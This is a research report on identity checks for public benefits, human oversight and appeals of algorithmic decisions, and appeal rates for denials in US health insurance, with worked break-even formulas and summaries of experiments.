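- 11 put it inside the form.
- 19 let people skip the check at first, or carry on after failing it.

These are counts of applications, not states, and one application can cover several programmes. In total, 42 applications included identity proofing in 2024, up from 37 in 2023. The three groups add up to more than 42, so they must overlap or come from slightly different counts.

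The agency's figures on abandoned applications leave out anyone who fails an identity check placed before the form. A SNAP applicant stuck at that check also gets a later filing date, and so loses days of benefits, unless she finds another way to file.

Unemployment insurance has the strictest checks of the programmes surveyed, and 24 state agencies use biometric methods such as an uploaded identity card and a live selfie. For WIC, the food programme for pregnant women and young children, the survey found biometric checks only in Michigan's application, where they are optional. Outside unemployment insurance, states mostly rely on questions about the applicant's past or on documents sent by post or shown in person.

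Twenty-one agencies offered a choice of methods, such as a selfie, a video call or a visit to a post office. Smaller demands, such as having an email address, can also exclude people. Three quarters of the applications required an online account, and about three quarters of those required an email address.

The survey describes the forms but not the people who fill them in. Beeck Center's *Unemployment Insurance Technology Pain Points Across Three States* adds some of that detail, using accounts from lawyers who help unemployed workers. In Michigan, a worker has to create a state account and enter a Social Security number before starting a claim, and then upload further proof such as a driving licence to finish it. The lawyers complain that people have no alternative when an online step fails. Because these lawyers mainly see clients whose claims have gone wrong, their accounts identify obstacles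 but can't show how common they are.

### A fallback with the same requirements

Login.gov, the shared federal sign-in service, asks users to photograph both sides of an unexpired state identity card. Users can go to a post office instead, either from the start or after a failed upload, but this fallback can help less than it seems to.

According to GAO's July 2026 testimony to Congress, people who take the post office route still have to enter the number of an unexpired card, a Social Security number and a phone number. Login.gov checks these details against databases before it issues the barcode they take to the counter. The post office route helps someone with a poor camera, but it would not help Duarte, whose document has expired. Her prepaid phone may also be a problem, because Login.gov checks that the number belongs to the applicant.

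Nine federal agencies told GAO about technical problems with Login.gov, including high failure rates. By July 2026, Login.gov had a public improvement plan and an advisory group, but it still had not agreed with the agencies on dates for fixing those problems.

### Social Security's retreat

In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced that people applying by phone would have to verify their identity online or in person. The agency was losing staff and closing offices at the time. Nextgov quoted Kathleen Romig, a Social Security expert at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, who said that phone fraud was not a major problem for the agency and that most of its overpayments were unrelated to fraud.

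The agency backed down in April, before the rule took effect, and kept accepting all types of claim by phone. Instead, it ran an automated fraud check on phone claims. According to an internal document that reporters obtained that May, the check had found two probably fraudulent claims among more than 110,000 and slowed the processing of retirement claims by a quarter.

The automated check surely missed some fraud, and publicity about stricter rules may have deterred some impostors. Even so, the check would have to have missed a great many cases for a rate of two in 110,000 to become a serious problem. The original rule never took effect, so nobody knows how many eligible people it would have kept from applying.

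### What happened to pandemic unemployment aid

The case for strict checks rests largely on fraud in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Federal auditors estimated in 2023 that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. They regarded identity fraud as a major contributor.

U.S. Digital Response's *Validate Identity* explains that state agencies' systems were designed to catch claimants who lied or made mistakes about their own circumstances. When large federal sums arrived, organised groups applied in other people's names. A system that checks whether Teresa Duarte lost her job does not detect that somebody else is claiming her money. Past data breaches had made the necessary personal details widely available, so questions that only the real person should have been able to answer offered little protection.

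Weak identity checks explain only part of the losses, though. Congress had created a new programme for gig workers and the self-employed and at first required no documents. Better identity checks would not have stopped people who invented past work under their own names. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* attributes a significant share of the losses to that decision by Congress. No official estimate separates losses from stolen identities from losses to people who made false claims under their own names, so nobody knows how much money better identity proofing would have saved.

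There is even less evidence for larger claims. The head of the government business of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity checks, told a congressional hearing that federal, state and local government could save $1 trillion a year by verifying identity, ending self-certification and monitoring more closely. The company did not tell Nextgov how he reached the figure. GAO's upper estimate for all fraud against the federal government is $521 billion a year, and GAO does not know how much of that involves identity.

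An agency's own statistics may not be enough to settle the question either. Arun Vemury, the Homeland Security official who ran the tests of identity products, told Nextgov that when a system rejects a real person, people can easily assume it has caught a fraudster. In the records, a real person who gives up after a failed selfie looks the same as an impostor who gives up. If the agency counts both as fraud prevented, the worst product in the General Services Administration's study would appear to save the most money. Assuming that rejected people are fraudsters can also lead to false fraud findings like Michigan's.

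Strict checks also miss some impostors. GAO reports that suspected fraudulent accounts passed Login.gov's version of NIST's level 2 check, and that the service's fraud team found signs of fraud in all of them. The team expected fraud attempts to become much more sophisticated. This is a reason to add other kinds of evidence and not to assume that a stricter check catches nearly everyone.

### Novissi: aid through a basic phone

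Togo took nearly the opposite approach from the Indian state's fingerprint readers when it set up Novissi, a cash programme for informal workers who lost income to pandemic restrictions in 2020. An applicant dialled a short code on any mobile phone and answered a few questions through number menus. She did not need internet access, and she did not have to send a photograph or visit an office. The system looked up her voter card number in the electoral register, which also listed her occupation and home district. If she qualified, the money usually arrived in a mobile account within minutes.

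Togo's Novissi program paid more than half a million people within months. Applicants had to provide little information because officials had recently registered voters in person for the 2020 presidential election. That registration had already covered the expensive part of the identity check, and most adults had a voter card. A country with an old or incomplete register could copy the phone menus and still exclude many people.

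The design excluded anyone without a voter card or access to a phone. It could also miss eligible people if the register had their work or address wrong. A street trader who had registered as a student, for instance, would have looked ineligible. A SIM card and a voter card number are also weak proof that the caller is the person on the register, but payments were low, roughly $20 a month, which limited what an impostor could gain from each claim.

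Later in 2020 the programme expanded to poor rural districts and used machine learning to pick out the poorest subscribers from their phone records. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with other ways of choosing recipients. The phone method wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. It wrongly left out 9% to 35% more than methods that rely on a full register of household poverty, which Togo did not have.

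Those figures concern who counted as poor enough. They do not measure how many impostors got in or how many honest people failed the voter card step, and a comparison with the American products would need the number of honest people who failed. Novissi shows that a program with a very light identity check can pay many people quickly, but it does not establish how much fraud occurred.

### Working out the trade-off

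With a running cost of $c$ per applicant added to the earlier inequality, a check pays for itself when

$$q\,d\,L > (1-q)\,f\,W + c$$

As before, $q$ is the share of applicants who are impostors, $d$ is the share of impostors the check stops, $f$ is the share of honest applicants who fail it, and $L$ and $W$ are the harm from each of the two kinds of mistake.

Suppose that 2% of applicants are impostors, the check stops 80% of them, 5% of honest applicants fail it, and each impostor accepted or honest applicant rejected costs $1,000. Per applicant, the check then prevents $0.02 \times 0.8 \times \$1{,}000 = \$16$ in losses and causes $0.98 \times 0.05 \times \$1{,}000 = \$49$, about three times as much, before any running cost.

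Solving for $q$ gives the level of fraud at which the check breaks even:

$$q^{*} = \frac{fW + c}{dL + fW}$$

With the same numbers and no running cost, that is about 5.9%. A fee of $2 per check raises it only to 6.1%, but the failure rate and the harm change it a great deal, as the table shows for $d = 80\%$, $L = \$1{,}000$ and $c = 0$.

| Honest applicants who fail | Harm of $250 each | Harm of $1,000 each | Harm of $3,000 each |
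|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 15.8% |
| 10.5% (Marmot) | 3.2% | 11.6% | 28.3% |
| 53.1% (Hedgehog) | 14.2% | 39.9% | 66.6% |

The $250 column might describe someone who gets the benefit a few weeks late, and the $3,000 column someone who loses it and then falls behind on the rent. Withholding a benefit can easily harm a poor household by more than the sum withheld, while a fraudulent claim usually costs an agency only the money it pays out.

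If 11% to 15% of applicants for pandemic unemployment aid had been impostors, this table implies that a check that failed 5% of honest people would have been well worth having at a harm of $1,000, and one as good as Marmot would have roughly broken even. But the auditors' percentages are shares of money and include fraud by people using their own names, so the true $q$ was probably lower. By contrast, Social Security's automated check found two probable frauds in 110,000 phone claims. At $1,000 each, that is a gain of about two cents per claim checked.

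The formula compares a check with no check, but agencies usually have some safeguards already. If matching against wage and address records already stops half the impostors the selfie would catch, the selfie's own $d$ falls to 40%, and the break-even point in the first example nearly doubles, to 11.1%. In Jharkhand, the fingerprint readers' $d$ for the main kind of theft was close to zero, so no level of theft could have made the readers worthwhile by themselves.

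A working fallback changes the result more than a moderately better camera check would. If the selfie check still fails 5% of honest applicants but a caseworker helps four out of five of them get through, the share who lose the benefit falls to 1% and the cost per applicant falls from $49 to $9.80. The check is then worth having at 2% fraud, provided that the caseworker doesn't approve impostors and that the caseworker's work and the applicants' extra time together cost less than the remaining $6.20 per applicant.

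Checking identity after filing, but before any payment, reduces $W$ instead. A failed selfie check may then cost Duarte a bus fare and a morning's wages rather than a month of housing benefit.

Agencies rarely know their own $q$ or $f$, but they could estimate both. Staff would have to draw a random sample of the applicants the check rejected, including those who never came back, and find out who they were. They would also have to identify the people in a sample of those who passed, since that group includes the impostors the check missed.

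## Experiments on appeals and on human reviewers

If Teresa Duarte passes the identity check but the agent still refuses her because of the old wage figure, she depends on an appeal and on the official who hears it. Researchers have mostly tested appeals and human reviewers separately. In some experiments, people rate how fair a process seems when it offers an appeal or involves a human. Others measure how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Most use scoring models or invented systems, and none involves a benefit claim.

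### Appeals against content moderation

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on automated moderation of social media posts. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings.

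The appeals that participants wrote may explain why. People disputed the decision, but they also objected to moderation itself, to leaving it to a machine and to inconsistent enforcement. A reviewer can restore a post but can't settle any of those other complaints. Duarte only wants the agency to correct one number, so an appeal may suit her better than it suited these users.

An explanation can also fail to give people what they need. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it required real names. He already had a good idea of what had gone wrong and needed somebody to fix it.

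### A rejected loan in 24 versions

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found more benefit from appeals. They told 267 people about Kim, an invented customer whose bank had rejected an online loan application. Each person read one of 24 versions of the story, which differed in four ways:

- Kim either learned how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result, or learned neither.
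- A bank employee either checked the cases in which the system had low confidence, or no human was involved.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information, or could ask a different human for a new decision on the same information.
- The loan was for a home or for a holiday.

Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, accounting for 22% of the variation in those ratings after the researchers set aside the other features' effects. A right to contest accounted for 14% of the variation in how fair the procedure seemed. Human oversight accounted for less than 1%, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The loan's purpose did not change any of these effects.

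Procedure mattered more than information to people's overall judgement of fairness. On a scale from −3 to 3, a one-point rise in the procedural rating was associated with a rise of 0.87 in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for the informational rating. A bank that explains its refusals well but allows no appeal may therefore gain little in perceived fairness.

Appeals had a smaller effect on Kim's sense of having a say. The two columns below show average agreement that Kim could express a view and that Kim could influence the outcome.

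| Version | Voice | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and send new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by a different human | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Every figure is below zero, so on average participants disagreed even when Kim could appeal. The two forms of appeal did not differ significantly in how fair they made the procedure seem. This is a little surprising, because only one of them would let Kim use a payslip to correct a wrong income figure.

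The human oversight tested was rather weak, since the employee saw only doubtful cases and perhaps nobody looked at Kim's. But Yurrita and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a human supervised every decision, which also made no detectable difference. In written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, while 47 valued the speed of a process without it.

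### A civil servant who decides

A later experiment found a large effect when the human had a bigger role. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rent property to holidaymakers, then surveyed 223 others about a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In half the scenarios, the AI sent the owner a warning letter by itself. In the other half, it flagged the address, and a civil servant weighed its output and decided whether to send the letter.

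The civil servant's involvement accounted for 32% of the variation in how able the decision-maker seemed and 18% of the variation in how benevolent it seemed. Fairness ratings were about 1.25 points higher with the civil servant involved, again on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants still rated the city's benevolence negatively on average, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without. Two other features, whether the AI followed rules or calculated probabilities and whether it used public records or camera footage, had no clear effect of their own.

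Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains much of the difference from the loan study. Kim's bank employee supervised a machine that made the decisions, whereas the civil servant made the decision with advice from a machine. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they rated fairness, which could have drawn their attention to the human.

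*Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports experiments in which participants often preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, especially when the algorithm brought them some benefit. Relative costs and benefits influenced their choices more than relative accuracy did. Many also stuck with the decision-maker they were first assigned, so an agency's default could affect how many people ask for human review.

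The loan and rental experiments can't show whether an appeal corrects a wrong decision. Participants judged a stranger's invented case in a few minutes, with no money at stake and no appeal to write. Real applicants face obstacles that these cases leave out. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports interviews with marginalised people in the United States and India about applying for public services and appealing. They needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but it wasn't enough, because some feared the consequences of complaining and others lacked legal knowledge. An applicant might therefore think an appeal process is fair and still be afraid to use it.

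### How a reviewer can make things worse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an official confirms Duarte's refusal because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as the age of her wage record.

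Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. Let $e$ be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and $a$ the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is

$$e(1-h) + (1-e)\,a$$

so review reduces errors only if

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,a$$

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, the review adds 45 new errors and the total rises from 100 to 105. Automation bias lowers $h$, the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. Algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of a system's advice, raises $a$, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. A count of overrides includes both kinds of change, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that the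 reviewer is good.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

The largest of these experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

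The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each applicant added up rows of numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also each received a loan of 100 tokens that grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

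Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the person they picked did well.

The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the advice. Professionals using either AI mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer account and shows the negative effects of this.

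| Who chose | Tokens repaid on a loan of 100 | Sums solved by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's recommendations alone | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| The generic AI's recommendations alone | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 tokens and solved 61 sums, so the professionals did about as well as if they had picked at random. They had some reason to ignore the fair hiring model, which barely beat a random choice. The researchers tested the models only on the group they had trained them on, so the recommendations look better here than they would on new applicants.

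Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even so, the generic AI shifted choices towards its own bias. The professionals somewhat favoured women when they chose without AI, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic one. In the longer report, the reversal appears mainly among men. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians, and it influenced Italian professionals more than German ones, although the Italians had shown no such bias when they chose alone.

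So the professionals ignored most of the useful information in the recommendations but still adopted part of the prejudice. They could not easily have noticed the prejudice while choosing. *Better together* explains that the AI Act expects overseers to respond to anomalies in a system's output, but a slight preference for men, spread over thousands of close choices, may not look anomalous in any one of them. To detect it, someone would have to compare the outcomes for men and women across many cases, which Gaudeul and colleagues recommend doing regularly.

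The professionals' own preferences mattered as much with an AI as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also pointed out that they had never learned whether their choices were right.

The task was narrow. A professional could not telephone an applicant, ask for a document or reject both candidates, and adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for most jobs. The experiment tests how people use a grade printed beside a short profile rather than how well an official examines a full case file.

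### Checking a language model's work

Reviewing an AI agent's work means checking a series of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident in its work while missing defects that raised no alarm.

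The trouble was that they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. In Duarte's case, a generic check might correctly confirm that the file is complete and that her wage figure came from the payroll database. A diagnostic check would involve finding out which weeks the figure covers and comparing it with her latest payslip.

Looking things up doesn't always help people spot an AI system's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged answers from a system they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, participants grew more confident in the system's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, some participants saw arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

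Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews for an office with 10,000 cases. One system was probably better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful. An agency that compares only accuracy when buying an agent would miss this difference.

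### What improves a review

Making people decide before they see the machine's answer is the best-supported remedy in this research. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make a person think before accepting advice, and reports that they reduce over-reliance. Duarte's caseworker would read her application and payslip, write down a provisional decision and only then open the agent's refusal. The drawback is that the caseworker does the whole job again, so the agency loses much of the time it bought the agent to save.

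According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. A reason such as "Wages of 1,900 from the March payroll file" takes a minute to check against a payslip. Three fluent paragraphs about household income would take much longer and might only make the refusal sound well considered.

In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, two researchers describe an experiment in which participants didn't learn to spot bad advice with practice. They kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

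Paying professionals more for better choices was not enough in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. All of them had this incentive, so the experiment can't show how they would have chosen without it. The researchers also didn't vary the time available. Most participants said they cared more about being correct than being fast, but officials with a hundred files waiting may not be able to put accuracy first.

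### Green's objection to oversight duties

If people review machines this badly, a law that requires human review could do harm. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on a survey of 41 policy documents. The documents range from the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions to a Washington State law that allows facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with meaningful human review.

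Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm and point to the human who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that human, who is usually a junior official with little control over the system.

The experiments support the first step fairly well, though not always for the reason people expect. In the Joint Research Centre's study, overseers failed to stop discrimination even though they ignored much of the advice. But The Parliament Magazine's article mentions child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's errors, and drivers who took over when an autonomous car was heading for danger. Oversight seems to work in some jobs and fail in others, and nobody can tell from a law's wording where it will work.

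There is less evidence for the second step. In the rental study, adding a civil servant made the process seem more capable and fairer to people who had no information about whether the civil servant caught any mistakes. This is the false reassurance Green worries about. But in Kim's experiment, people did not view the bank more favorably for having an overseer. Green is also mainly concerned with agencies and legislators, and none of these experiments tests whether officials buy worse systems when they know that a human will check the output.

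Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight, not with unsupervised algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Systems that violate fundamental rights or are unsuited to the decision would be rejected at the start, regardless of how much human supervision was planned.

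The Joint Research Centre's results support this emphasis on the choice of system. Replacing the generic AI with the fair one removed the bias against women, which had persisted even when professionals had full power to override the AI. But the professionals still brought their own preferences about nationality to the decisions.

Critics of the AI Act have made less drastic proposals. Walter (2023) would use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand, and the Parliament Magazine's article proposes that the law require tests of oversight. Both proposals overlap with Green's demand for evidence but drop the public vote of approval. They are also easier to put into practice. An agency could measure $h$ and $a$ by slipping files with known errors into its caseworkers' normal work and counting how many they catch and how many correct decisions they spoil.

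Green's critique applies less directly to appeals. He defines human oversight as judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, and Duarte's appeal comes later. Her appeal also adds a fact the overseer never had, which is that her employer cut her hours. *Confirmation bias* re-examines earlier, more hopeful experiments on human oversight and finds that people probably did well partly because they knew things the model did not.

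Appealed decisions may also be wrong more often than decisions overall. Suppose half of 100 appealed refusals are wrong. The reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 40% of wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 5% of correct ones, would fix 20 refusals and introduce two or three new errors. Reviewing only appeals would therefore reduce errors, whereas reviewing every decision slightly increased them, but 30 people with valid appeals would still lose.

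This advantage disappears if the official only rereads the agent's payroll record. None of the experiments compared reviewers who had an applicant's objection and documents with reviewers who had only the machine's output, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

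## Appeal records and surveys: how many people challenge denials

An appeal can correct the decision to refuse Teresa Duarte only if she files one. The best records of how often people appeal come from US health insurance. Insurers report how many requests they denied but not which denials involved AI, so the totals mix decisions by staff, fixed rules, scoring models and newer AI tools in unknown proportions.

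*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, describes a bill in Congress that would require some insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI. KFF thinks AI and electronic systems partly explain why insurers now typically answer within about a day. But a fast denial is weak evidence that AI was involved, because a clerk can also refuse a request quickly.

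### Four million denials

Medicare is the public health insurance for older and some disabled Americans, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private insurers run. Nearly all its members need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to cover the treatment before the patient receives it.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Almost three quarters of the denials were outright refusals. In the rest, the insurer approved only part of the request, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed the denial in 80.7% of the appeals.

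Denial rates are a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member. Both therefore issued about 13 denials for every 100 members.

### What appeals leave uncorrected

The 2024 figures imply about 471,500 appeals and 380,500 reversals, so insurers reversed 9.3% of all their denials. People appealed another 2.2% and lost, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. If $r$ is the share of unappealed denials that were also wrong, and every appeal ended in the right result, then

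$$\text{wrong share of all denials} = 9.3\% + 88.5\% \times r$$

| Value of $r$ | Wrong share of all denials | Wrong denials that nobody appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3% | 0 |
| 20% | 27.0% | about 726,000 |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | about 2.9 million |

The first row assumes that everyone with a good case appealed, and the last row assumes that people with good and bad cases were equally likely to appeal. Neither assumption is plausible, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which raises the success rate of appeals.

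Appeals in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fit this explanation. In 2022, people appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport, but only 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. Medicare Advantage fits less well. Among the large insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest success rate, at 51.0%, so selection evidently isn't the only thing that differs between insurers.

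The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) came closer to measuring $r$. Its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) uses a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors read the medical records when a case depended on clinical need. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the denials were for care that met the rules.

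In one of these cases, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within the previous five years. The insurer's criteria allowed one such device every five years. Medicare's rules had no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

The sample included denials that nobody appealed, so it gives a rough estimate of $r$. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers reversed 82% of those, or about 6% of all denials. If all of these reversals were among the 13% that met the rules, $r$ was about 7%. If none were, because every successful appeal depended on new documents, $r$ was about 14%. If the same range held in 2024, between 250,000 and 500,000 wrong denials would have gone unappealed.

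That estimate rests on one week of decisions, and the rules have changed since. Since 2024, insurers have had to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which should prevent some denials like the one for the walker. The reviewers also judged only whether the insurer had enough on file to approve the request, so a patient who needed the treatment but whose doctor forgot to send a scan would count as correctly refused. KFF gives missing documents as one possible reason so many appeals succeed.

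The inspector general also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18% of the refused requests met the rules. Some of these mistaken refusals came from faults in ordinary claims software. One insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider and so treated it as outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered this only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. An appeal can correct one such error but leave any others in place unless somebody looks for the cause.

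### Success depends on the service

The overall success rate is 80.7%, but it varies widely by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after a hospital stay. In June 2024, the 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of these requests. People appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

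Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose nH Predict algorithm is the subject of a lawsuit. The subsidiary denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. The inspector general suspects inadequate training and oversight of contractors. The comparison is between companies, not between decisions made with and without an algorithm, so it can't show how much software contributed.

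Appeals over other care after a hospital stay succeeded much less often. ASHE, an association for people who run hospital buildings, summarises a companion report in which insurers reversed 36% of the appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% of those for inpatient rehabilitation. The rehabilitation rates ranged from 14% to 86%. A patient deciding whether to appeal would learn more from the rate for her own insurer and service than from a national average, but the federal government does not routinely collect Medicare Advantage figures by service.

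### Why the 2025 figures look lower

Insurers have also had to publish figures for 2025 on their own websites. KFF collected the largest insurers' figures and found that these companies reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% in the Marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act.

The 2025 Medicare Advantage figure and the earlier, much higher 80.7% measure different things. The 2025 figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests, leaves out prescription drugs, and comes from six insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members. KFF also had to weight the insurers by membership, because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals behind their percentages.

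Weighting alone could produce much of the fall. If one insurer reverses 90% of 1,000 appeals and another of equal size reverses 40% of 100, the reversal rate is 85% when all appeals are counted together (940 of 1,100) but 65% when the two insurers' rates are averaged by membership. Like the second insurer, Kaiser has members who rarely appeal, so it barely affects a count of all appeals, but its 40% reversal rate in 2025 counts in proportion to its membership in the weighted average.

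Without those counts, nobody can work out a 2025 appeal rate or repeat the calculation of uncorrected errors. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of denials on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. A federal rule proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the counts as well as the percentages.

### Three appeals per thousand denied claims

The appeal rate is far lower for Marketplace claims, where the patient has already had the treatment and the dispute is over the bill. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied in-network claims and at least 262,982 appeals, a rate of about 0.3%. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials. KFF gives this as 66% of appeals, but its counts give 63%.

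Many of the 85 million denials may have cost the patient nothing, so we can't conclude that 99.7% of these people gave up money they were owed. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. When a provider files a new claim instead of correcting the old one, the old one still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one. An agency's published appeal rate for its AI agent would be similarly misleading if the agency counted every rejected upload as a refusal.

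### Automatic referral to an outside reviewer

If a Medicare Advantage patient loses the first appeal, the insurer must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, and must authorise the care if the reviewer disagrees with the denial. Medicaid patients in privately run plans have to request any outside review themselves.

HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) compares Medicaid and Medicare Advantage in 2019. The Medicaid figures cover 115 plans in 37 states, and the Medicare Advantage appeal rate comes from KFF.

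| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Denials appealed to the insurer | 7.5% | 11% |
| Appeals in which the insurer reversed itself, wholly or partly | 82% | 36% |
| Upheld denials that went to an outside medical reviewer | All, automatically | 5%, in the 14 states that offered it |
| Outside medical reviews that reversed the denial | 9% | 46% |

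The inspector general suggests that automatic referral has a "sentinel effect". Insurers know an outsider will see every denial they uphold, so they review the first appeal more carefully and leave fewer mistakes to find. The low 9% fits this account.

The sentinel effect is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the two programmes cover different patients and different care. Some later figures suggest that other things matter too. Every Medicare Advantage insurer faces automatic referral, yet in 2024 the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In 2025, UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans, which have no automatic referral. Nobody has separated the sentinel effect from the effect of company policy.

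Automatic referral would also help more patients get care, however insurers respond to it. Of every 100 denials that a Medicaid plan upholds, about five reach an outside medical reviewer and two or three are reversed. If all 100 went to a reviewer who reversed only 9%, nine patients would get their care. People who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which helps explain their higher success rate, but most patients with a good case never ask.

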